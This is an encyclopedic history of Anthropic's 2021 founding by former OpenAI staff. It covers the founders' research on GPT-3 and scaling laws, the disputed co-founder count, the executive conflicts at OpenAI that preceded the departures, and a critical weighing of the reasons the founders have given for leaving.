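# The founding of Anthropic in 2021 by former OpenAI staff

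## Who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and what had they done there?

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude language models, in January 2021. The two rivals are both based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela led the group that left OpenAI and have run Anthropic ever since, he as chief executive and she as president. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The documents it had to file beforehand settled some questions about its early history and raised others, including who counts as a founder.

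### OpenAI up to 2020

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said they wanted to develop AI for the good of humanity, without owing anyone a financial return. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Research on that scale needed more computing power than donations could buy, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit, whose board controlled both. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. By 2020 the founders of Anthropic were working for an unusual hybrid, a company controlled by a charity and backed by Microsoft. That year OpenAI also released what it called its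 first commercial product, a service that gave outside programmers access to its new model, GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020).

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Its ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples typed into the prompt surprised researchers more than its fluent prose did. Earlier models had usually needed retraining on thousands of examples for each new task.

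OpenAI had some reason to expect that a model of this size would be worth the expense. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 paper, ten researchers trained many models of different sizes and measured their "loss", which is higher when a model predicts text badly. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data or computing power increases. When nothing else is limiting, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.076, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. Ten times the data lowers it by about 20%, and ten times the computing power, used efficiently, by about 11%. These regularities, known as "scaling laws", held across several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a very expensive one would perform.

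The other important technique in this history is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, described it in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to predict which behavior people will prefer, and the system then learns to behave in ways that network scores highly. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, a skill that is hard to write a scoring rule for. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing pieces of text.

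### The founders' work at OpenAI

Dario Amodei came to OpenAI in 2016 from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Shortly before the move, he and five colleagues, including future Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper was an early attempt to turn general worries about AI into questions that machine learning researchers could work on. At OpenAI, Amodei rose to vice president of research. When he left, the company credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction jointly with Sutskever.

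Amodei makes a stronger claim in the biography on his own website, where he says he "led the development" of both models and is a "co-inventor" of RLHF. The claim about GPT-3 is well supported. His coauthors name him as the leader of the research in the contributions statement at the end of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). On the GPT-2 paper, he shares the senior position with Sutskever, and Alec Radford is the first author. "Co-inventor" seems fair if it refers to RLHF in its modern form. He was the last of six authors on the 2017 paper, and Paul Christiano was the first. The six acknowledged that others had trained systems on human preferences before them, and presented their own contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks.

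Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018 and was vice president of safety and policy by the time she left. She was a manager and is not listed as an author on the GPT-3 or scaling-law papers. Author lists are poor evidence of what people who hire, organize and run teams did, so her part in OpenAI's work is harder to document from the technical record than a researcher's or engineer's.

Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University, and he listed both the university and OpenAI as affiliations on the two 2020 papers. He and Sam McCandlish, who also trained as a physicist, share first authorship of the scaling-law paper. In 2018 they had worked with Dario Amodei on a way to predict how much data a training run can usefully process at once. The GPT-3 paper's statement of contributions credits them with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep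 improving, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model and data size. McCandlish also led that paper's analysis of how performance changed with size.

Tom Brown is the first author of the GPT-3 paper, one of four who share equal credit for it. He helped build the system for training a model too large to fit on a single chip, and he ran training experiments. He is also a co-author of the 2017 RLHF paper and of the scaling-law paper, for which he worked on the software behind the models.

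Benjamin Mann is listed directly after Brown on the GPT-3 paper, also with equal credit. He worked on the same training system. He and Radford also collected and filtered the training text, removed duplicates, and checked how much it overlapped with the tests the team planned to use. The overlap check was important because a model trained on a test's answers will score well on it without having learned anything general.

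Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, was OpenAI's policy director. Much of his work concerned what a laboratory should do before it releases a powerful model. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 out of concern about misuse, then released it in stages, finishing in November. Clark co-wrote OpenAI's report on the staged release. He also led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical and social effects.

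Chris Olah had also come from Google Brain. He led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. In *Zoom In*, a March 2020 article, he and five colleagues argued that researchers can study a network's parts much as biologists study cells. They traced how an image-recognition network combines units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies to detect a car. Neither of the two language-model papers lists him as an author.

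Six of these eight people were among the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper, and four were among the ten who wrote the scaling-law paper, including both of its leaders. That was a heavy loss for one project, but Radford, who had first shown that language models can learn from examples in a prompt, stayed at OpenAI. So did Sutskever and Nick Ryder, another of the four who share first credit for GPT-3.

### Seven founders, or eight?

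Anthropic officially has seven co-founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, names Dario and Daniela Amodei on its cover pages "together with our five other co-founders". The five are Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Press profiles from the weeks around the share sale give the same number. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found seven people with nearly identical stakes. Euronews' *Meet the Anthropic founders whose fortunes could grow by billions* (2026), Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026) and The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) also count seven. These profiles add little independent support, since the filing was already public when they appeared.

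The list omits Mann, whom many other lists include as an eighth founder. Zara Stone drew attention to the omission in the San Francisco Standard on the day of the filing, in *Origin of Mann* (October 2026). Dina (2026) followed up her report in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* and found that a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus addresses the omission. There Anthropic writes that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been part of the company since its founding in January 2021, but is not one of the "co-founders" mentioned elsewhere in the document. The seven belong to a company called the Founder LLC, which holds a special share with 50.1% of the shareholders' voting power. Because Mann is not one of them, he has no say in how it votes.

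According to Stone's reporting, as Dina relays it, Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at a Bloomberg event in 2024, and a company video that December, billed as a conversation with the co-founders, featured seven people. The count of seven is therefore at least two years older than the filing, which makes it less likely that Anthropic simply cut Mann from the list when control of a very valuable company was at stake.

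Anthropic has not been consistent, however. Less than two weeks before it filed, it called him "cofounder Ben Mann" in an announcement about its new Singapore office. Outsiders have also used the title. *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), an interview transcript, introduces him as an Anthropic co-founder, and in it he uses "we" when he describes the decision to leave OpenAI. After the filing, a company spokesperson told the Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that it was "still fair" to call him a cofounder. Dina quotes no explanation for the distinction.

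The disagreement seems to be about a title and the rights attached to it, since everyone involved accepts that Mann was there from the start. Anthropic formally recognizes seven co-founders, but eight is a reasonable count of the founding team if it includes Mann, who helped build GPT-3, left with the others and was at the new company in its first month.

### The others who left

Press coverage in 2021 gave a third number, eleven, for the employees who had departed, a wider group than the founders. OpenAI had announced on December 29, 2020 only that Dario Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably focus more on research than on products. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted a link to the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about risks from AI, and asked whether anyone knew what the project was.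 Commenters on his post, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (2020), gradually assembled a list that helps to show who may have been among the eleven.

Clark and Olah had announced their own departures on Twitter. One commenter relayed a report from Gwern Branwen, a well-known independent writer on AI, that Brown, McCandlish, Mann and Tom Henighan had also left. Another cited LinkedIn profiles that appeared to show Daniela Amodei leaving in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. This evidence is secondhand, and LinkedIn dates are self-reported, but the names have proved accurate. A later commenter noted that about 90% of the people discussed there were by then working for Anthropic.

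Three of the people on that list joined Anthropic early without being called founders:

- Tom Henighan was the third author of the scaling-law paper. He was also a lead author of a sequel, published in October 2020, that found similar curves for models of images, video and mathematics.
- Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, worked on policy at OpenAI. For the GPT-3 paper she helped to test whether people could tell the model's news articles from human ones. With the largest model they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.
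- Nicholas Joseph worked on models that write computer code, and he is among the authors of OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model, Codex.

Commenters in the thread thus mentioned ten people who went to Anthropic. Kaplan, whom they did not mention, would bring the total to eleven, the figure reported in the press. The match could be a coincidence, and because the departures were spread over about three months, any total depends on the date of the count. Danny Hernandez, who had written an influential OpenAI analysis of the growth in computing power with Dario Amodei in 2018, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic during 2021. By December he was an author on Anthropic's first large paper about language models.

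Some people left OpenAI in the same weeks for other work. The most important was Paul Christiano, the first author of the RLHF paper, who led the team working on making language models do what people want. One commenter in the LessWrong thread had written that the departures made OpenAI look worse for AI risk, and that the biggest remaining uncertainty was what would happen to Christiano and his team. Another soon reported that Christiano had left too. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit for theoretical work on the same problem, instead of joining Anthropic. Jacob Jackson, a coauthor of the October 2020 scaling paper, left to build Same Energy, an image search engine.

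Their departures suggest that the people who left OpenAI that winter may not all have been part of a single walkout. Safety research at OpenAI also continued. Jan Leike, the second author of the RLHF paper, had just arrived to lead the alignment team, and he stayed until 2024, when he too moved to Anthropic.

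## What happened inside OpenAI before the group resigned in December 2020?

The core of the group left together, after about three years of quarrels with OpenAI's other leaders over money, safety and who should be in charge. Few details were public until 2026. In March, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published an article, also carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, based on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the companies' leaders. In April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article in The New Yorker that drew on documents including Dario Amodei's own notes. In September, The Atlantic published an article by Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat messages for his book *The AGI Chronicles*. Two detailed Chinese summaries of Roose's findings, Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*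 and QbitAI's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), disagree on a few points.

Most of the people who made the harshest accusations are unnamed. Some may have spoken to more than one reporter, so agreement between the articles is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The "countries plan"

Hagey traces the friction to a San Francisco house that Dario Amodei shared in 2016 with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy tied to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Greg Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, often visited. In one debate he argued that AI's makers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei thought the government should hear first. Brockman took this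 to mean they did not want the public to know. He later saw the exchange as an example of how OpenAI and Anthropic differ.

The first serious conflicts came in 2017, when OpenAI had about 60 employees and relied mainly on Elon Musk for money. At Musk's request, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Hagey reports that Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

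That fall Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could help AI companies coordinate with one another and eventually with the US government. According to Futurism's summary of The New Yorker's findings, the adviser hoped to avoid something like a nuclear arms race. The same presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. That group includes Russia and China. According to Hagey, Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

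Five people familiar with the plan described it to Roose. In Long's summary, Brockman and Sutskever imagined an auction in which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies because it would matter so much to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. QbitAI describes a more gradual change, in which a proposed alliance of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits turned into a contest for early access.

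The New Yorker also described a possible bidding war. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* relays an account of the scheme from Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time. Clark called it "a prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each party's pursuit of its own interest leaves everyone worse off. Each government would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous to be the one that did not. Clark's account is somewhat credible because he was there and gave his name, but he also co-founded OpenAI's main rival.

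In December 2017, Amodei put his objections in an email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. He wrote that the plan would make an arms race worse, could contribute to human rights atrocities, and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He also warned that OpenAI could lose control over how governments used the technology. The plan also called the laboratory's purpose into question, since an organization that sold access to AGI to the highest bidder would struggle to claim that it was working for all of humanity.

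OpenAI rejects this account. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered turning itself into an international collaboration, but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The company told The New Yorker that nobody had taken such a plan seriously and that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to encourage cooperation between nations. Farrow and Marantz, who had reviewed documents from the time, maintained that the plan was real.

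The story had reached the press before any of these investigations. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reported in 2024 that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had heard it "from multiple people". Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI years after 2017, so his account is hearsay, but it suggests that some people at the company had already heard the story.

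Both sides accept that OpenAI's leaders discussed some arrangement with governments, but they disagree about whether it amounted to a sale and how far it got. Amodei's email seems to be the best evidence that someone had proposed trading access for money. He sent it at the time to the people allegedly behind the idea, and he would have had little reason to argue with them against something nobody had suggested. The email is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have gone through with the plan. Hagey found that the idea circulated only briefly, while in Roose's account OpenAI didn't shelve it until Microsoft invested in 2019.

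### Promises, credit and the language project

Musk left OpenAI in early 2018, and Sam Altman took on a larger role. Altman and Amodei agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. The two promises do not strictly contradict each other, but Amodei felt that they did, and it is hard to say that people who can dismiss the chief executive are not in charge.

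The next fight was over the language models that became the GPT series. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for them, and Daniela Amodei led the project with him, though her role isn't apparent from the technical papers' author lists. Brockman wanted to join, but Dario Amodei, then research director, firmly opposed it, and Brockman asked Altman to intervene. Daniela told Brockman no. When Altman pressed her to compromise, she said she would rather give up leading the project than have Brockman on it, and Altman asked her to stay.

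At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified, Hagey writes, and felt that the executives were using his preferences in their own fight. Brockman and Altman reluctantly gave in to the Amodeis. In Hagey's account, the dispute was about who would control OpenAI's most promising research, not about safety.

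Amodei also felt he received too little credit. He complained that Altman played down his role, and resented Brockman for discussing OpenAI's charter on a podcast when Brockman had contributed less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and he was angry to learn the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. The following year he asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November 2019 wrote to the board that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in", according to the email.

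### The Microsoft deal and the merge-and-assist clause

Amodei's most specific complaint about safety concerned a promise in the charter OpenAI published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Insiders called the promise the merge-and-assist clause. It was meant to keep the leading laboratories from cutting corners on safety to beat each other by a few months.

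Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker investigation, reports that Amodei's notes show that he advocated for the clause. Keeping it intact was his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. According to Roose, the investment put the clause at risk. OpenAI would most likely help a rival on that scale by letting the rival acquire it, so if Microsoft could veto an acquisition, it could stop OpenAI from keeping its promise. Amodei wanted the contract to rule out a veto, but it did not, and he concluded that the deal had made the clause worthless.

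The two summaries of Roose differ on what happened in between. In Long's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei believed that Altman had either conceded it to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied to him. In QbitAI's version, Altman agreed to handle the matter, then failed to get the term into the contract and let Amodei think he had discussed it with Microsoft. In both versions, Amodei accuses Altman of misleading him. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

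That reply neither confirms nor denies the accusation. The evidence for it comes mostly from Amodei, who had begun to record occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. His notes are good evidence of what he believed at the time, but they are less reliable on what Altman said to Microsoft, and someone keeping a list of another person's deceptions may be quick to add to it. The accounts in The New Yorker and The Atlantic may also rely partly on these notes, in which case they are not independent of each other.

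The clause mattered little in practice in 2019, since no laboratory was thought to be within two years of AGI. OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether a rival deserved its help, so the clause always depended on its leaders' goodwill. But for Amodei it was a test of whether a written commitment would hold once a large investor objected, and he seems to have decided that it would not.

### The plotting accusation

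A few months after the promotion, Altman called the Amodeis into a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela brought in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

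This account is Hagey's, and she does not include a response from Altman. Four people were in the room by the end, and she does not say which of them, if any, told her what happened. If the story is accurate, it reflects badly on Altman's honesty, but it does not show that his suspicion was baseless, because the executive said only that she had not been his source. Altman also had some reason to be nervous about the board, because Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, was on it.

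By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it beforehand to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

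Other colleagues also found the Amodeis difficult. People at OpenAI nicknamed the siblings and their allies "the pandas" after a costume of Dario's. The group had private Slack channels and used safety jargon that outsiders could not follow. One former colleague told Roose that Dario annoyed people outside the safety teams by declaring that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, as a shortcut to winning any argument. According to QbitAI, some managers suspected that he was using safety to gain power over decisions. Dario believed that management would override any safety measure that got in the way of business.

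Former colleagues described Amodei similarly to The New York Times for a profile published in November 2026. They said he was energetic and extremely stubborn, and that after an argument he sometimes went to the office library and watched YouTube videos to calm down. Amodei declined to be interviewed for the profile, according to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026).

### GPT-3's first customers

In 2020 OpenAI began letting selected customers test GPT-3 before its wider release. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman who had been approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned, and suspected that management had bypassed the review process to sell the product faster.

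QbitAI places this episode before Microsoft's July 2019 investment, but that cannot be right, because GPT-3 did not exist then. The accusation is also one of the weaker ones, because a customer list can grow for innocent reasons as a test expands, and neither Chinese summary of Roose includes an explanation from Altman. The longer list could be evidence of deception if Altman knew about it when he answered, but nothing in the summaries shows that he did.

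The same test led to another dispute. Altman met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and suggested giving him early access. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and Clark thought he was too unstable to be trusted with an unreleased model. Clark blocked the invitation, but Amodei still seems to have taken the episode as more evidence of Altman's poor judgment.

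### "The Divorce"

Amodei had been thinking about leaving since at least 2019. That year he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, but Jared Kaplan suggested gathering the people who cared most about safety and starting a company.

By late 2020 the group had seven members and a secret Slack channel called "BATNA". The name stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business school term for what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. They used the channel to discuss which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

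Amodei meanwhile gave Altman conditions for staying. According to Roose, they included giving the safety team, which Amodei led, a veto over new product releases. Long adds that Amodei expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would at least force a compromise. Hagey instead reports that when Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

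These demands could all be parts of one list, but they suggest different reasons for the dispute. A safety veto suggests a disagreement over principle, while the demands in Hagey's account would have removed Amodei from Altman's authority and separated him from a rival. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, because a veto would also have given Amodei control over OpenAI's commercial plans, and someone who no longer trusted Altman to keep safety promises might reasonably have wanted a different boss. OpenAI refused the veto, and the talks moved on to how to separate.

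In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a long memo contrasting two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by selling useful products, which would one day include AGI. A "public good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI would bring. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market.

Participants called the exit talks "The Divorce". The group hired lawyers, and Daniela led the negotiations. As Long reports the settlement, it had three main parts:

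- The departing group had a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted, after which they would not poach anyone for a year.
- They could take some internal research documents with them.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

None of the articles reproduces the agreement, but the staggered departures of early 2021 are roughly consistent with the hiring terms. Later moves may not have broken the agreement either, since QbitAI describes a ban only on active recruiting. If Roose's sources are right about the non-disparagement term, it may be one reason both companies said so little about the split at first.

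At a video meeting in December 2020, Altman gave OpenAI's staff an update on research and then handed over to Amodei, who calmly announced that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organization focused on safety. Employees posted shocked messages in the chat and wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Clark typed "I love you all". The screens of all seven then went black because OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

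The lockout was abrupt, but the resignations cannot have surprised OpenAI, because the two sides had already negotiated the terms. Companies often cut off access immediately when people leave to join or start a competitor. A few hours later, the seven toasted on their own video call. Others left over the next few weeks, and Hagey puts the total at the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen more.

OpenAI publicly announced the departures on December 29 in a short, friendly post titled "Organizational update". Altman thanked Amodei, wished him and his co-founders well, and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". The post also quoted Amodei's remarks at the staff meeting, where he thanked Altman and said that everyone in the field shared the goal of safe AGI and needed to work together. OpenAI also announced that Mira Murati, one of the executives with whom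 Daniela had clashed, would take charge of research, product and partnerships, and that making AI safer would be a key part of her job.

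## What reasons have the founders given for leaving, and how well do they hold up?

The founders have given four reasons for leaving. They thought that OpenAI gave safety too little weight, that they could not trust its leaders, that commercial pressure was distorting its decisions, and that they would do better to build their own organization than to keep fighting over someone else's. At first they talked almost entirely about the last reason. Dario Amodei now puts the most weight on trust. He has done most of the talking, so the founders' public explanation is largely his.

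### From a "research bet" to a "clean experiment"

Anthropic announced its first large investment on May 28, 2021. *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of public notes on the company, quotes its stated goal of making research advances that lead to "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying those systems for people's benefit. The page also quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. The commercial explanation therefore came first from anonymous sources.

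The Amodeis gave a fuller account in a March 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. Daniela said the seven wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who shared a coherent vision. Dario summed up the bet as "scaling plus safety". He said they had been making it inside a larger organization and came to want one that would make every strategic decision with the bet in mind. This implies that OpenAI was not fully committed to the bet, but neither of them criticized OpenAI directly.

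In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario gave a little more detail. He said his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that this alone would not give them good values. He added, "We really trusted each other," but did not name anyone the group distrusted.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei disputes the well-known story of the split. He says it is "false" that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal. He also denies that they objected to commercialization, since they had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI commercialized, and he had been involved in selling it. He says their concern was how to do these things in a way that was "cautious, straightforward, honest", and asks how safety could be more than "something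 we say because it helps with recruiting". He refuses to discuss anyone else's vision, but says that arguing with a boss about their vision is "incredibly unproductive" and that it is better to leave with people you trust and run a "clean experiment" that others can copy if it works.

Amodei's denial about Microsoft is narrower than it sounds. He conceded to Fridman that there had been many questions about how to do the deal, and by Roose's account he had concluded that its terms made the merge-and-assist clause worthless. He may have been happy to take Microsoft's money but lost faith in Altman over how the contract turned out. If so, the deal did lead to the split, as the anonymous sources said, even though Amodei did not object to the deal itself.

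The other founders have said much less. Anthropic filmed a conversation among all seven and released it in December 2024, but they talked mainly about how they had come to work on AI together. Daniela recalled that OpenAI had attracted her because it was a nonprofit full of well-meaning people who seemed "a little bit of a mess". TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of what is probably the same conversation, quotes one founder's explanation for the new company: "We just felt like it was our duty."

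Benjamin Mann, whom Anthropic does not count among its seven founders, explained the safety reason most plainly in his 2025 interview. He said Altman used to describe OpenAI as having three tribes, for safety, research and startups, that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this view was wrong because safety was supposed to be the whole company's mission. He said the group felt that safety was not the top priority when OpenAI faced hard choices.

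Daniela Amodei still prefers the independence explanation. In a 2026 talk at Stanford's business school, she said the group was "running towards something, versus running away from something", and that it was easier to build what they had in mind in a new company (McDowell, 2026).

### The turn to trust

Dario had become much blunter by then. In an interview that seems to date from July 2025, reported by The Decoder, he said it is no use working for "someone whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". He did not say whom he meant, but most listeners probably knew. He had led the GPT-3 project, but other leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases.

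Amodei was more explicit about which reasons mattered most in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened. In the full interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said there had been valid disagreements about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it was hard to stay because of the feeling that someone's values "are not what they say they are", along with "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

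Bloomberg's clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), keeps Amodei's accusation intact but makes his answer seem more combative. The editors cut his opening remark that Anthropic also faces difficult issues every day and doesn't know whether it is deciding them correctly, and his closing remark that the example Anthropic sets matters more than "any drama about who left". They also moved a later exchange about "untrustworthy actors" in the industry to just before the question about OpenAI. Amodei does not name Altman in his answer, although the clip's title does.

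Business Today (2026) reported that concerns about AI safety and governance had led Amodei to leave, although he had just said that disagreements over safety would not have been enough to make him leave.

The founders' letter for the 2026 share offering was addressed to investors. Anthropic introduces it with a passage about the good that AI could do if people manage it well, including faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the founders have also told investors they would make one past decision again, apparently their choice to keep Claude from the public before ChatGPT came out because they feared starting a race.

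### Why they said so little at first

The two sides reportedly promised not to disparage each other, which could explain much of the early tact. In interviews from 2022 to 2024, the Amodeis described their own plans at length but would not characterize anyone else's, as one would expect under such a promise. OpenAI released many former employees from non-disparagement obligations in May 2024 but excluded mutual ones, so an agreement like this would probably have remained in force.

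The promise is harder to reconcile with what Amodei has said since 2025. It may have expired, or he may have thought he was safe as long as he named nobody. OpenAI may also have been reluctant to enforce it in public. Amodei was less guarded in private. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) describes a leaked message to Anthropic's staff in which he called OpenAI's messaging about its new Pentagon contract "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies".

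The founders also had ordinary reasons to be polite in 2021. They had friends at OpenAI, and their new company had no product and hired from the same small field. By 2026 Anthropic was OpenAI's main rival and journalists had already published most of the story, so the founders had much less to lose by speaking candidly.

Speaking openly about distrust had also become commercially useful to Amodei. In the Bloomberg interview he argued that business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, "care a lot about trust", and a story about honest people leaving dishonest ones is good advertising to them. That is a reason for caution about the emphasis he now gives to trust. But his notes on Altman date from his time at OpenAI, so he did not invent the distrust afterwards. His motives are hard to rank exactly, but trust was almost certainly among them well before he said so in public.

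### Safety and commercial pressure

Whether OpenAI gave safety too little weight depends on what one thinks would have been enough. It let Amodei build a large safety team and released GPT-2 in stages, but it would not give that team a veto over products. Jan Leike, who later led alignment there, reached a conclusion much like Mann's. When he left for Anthropic in 2024, he wrote, as Goldman recalls, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is useful support because Leike was not part of the 2020 quarrels, but he was judging OpenAI after ChatGPT, and after many of the people who cared most about safety had left.

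Although the founders complained about commerce, they never objected to companies making money. Amodei told Chang that he had learned from other companies to avoid a business model that conflicts with one's values, because the company will end up either betraying its values or becoming irrelevant. He thinks consumer products reward companies for holding people's attention, whereas businesses pay for models that are useful and predictable. This view is more developed than anything he is known to have said in 2020, and Anthropic's later success with business customers may have influenced it.

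Anthropic's own record gives this reason mixed support. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that safety and revenue had until recently been "100% in alignment", because businesses do not want models that make things up. She said the conflict now is over timing, because customers want powerful models before Anthropic is sure they are safe. Her brother Dario has been gloomier, and described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" in remarks that Fortune (2025) published. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profit.

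Anthropic has sometimes accepted commercial losses. Amodei told Chang that it lost several hundred million dollars by cutting off access to its models in China, and that holding back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release had hurt its business. These are his own estimates. The pressure he complained about at OpenAI seems to have been real, but the founders did not escape it by leaving.

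### Did they speed up the race they feared?

Many people who worry about AI risk doubt that safety was the motive because of the group's work at OpenAI. Its members led the work on GPT-3, and most of them helped show that larger models would keep getting better. In *Empire of AI*, her 2025 history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for going more gradually. He thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then wait before releasing the result. Because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their bosses to do the same. The group then left OpenAI and started another competitor.

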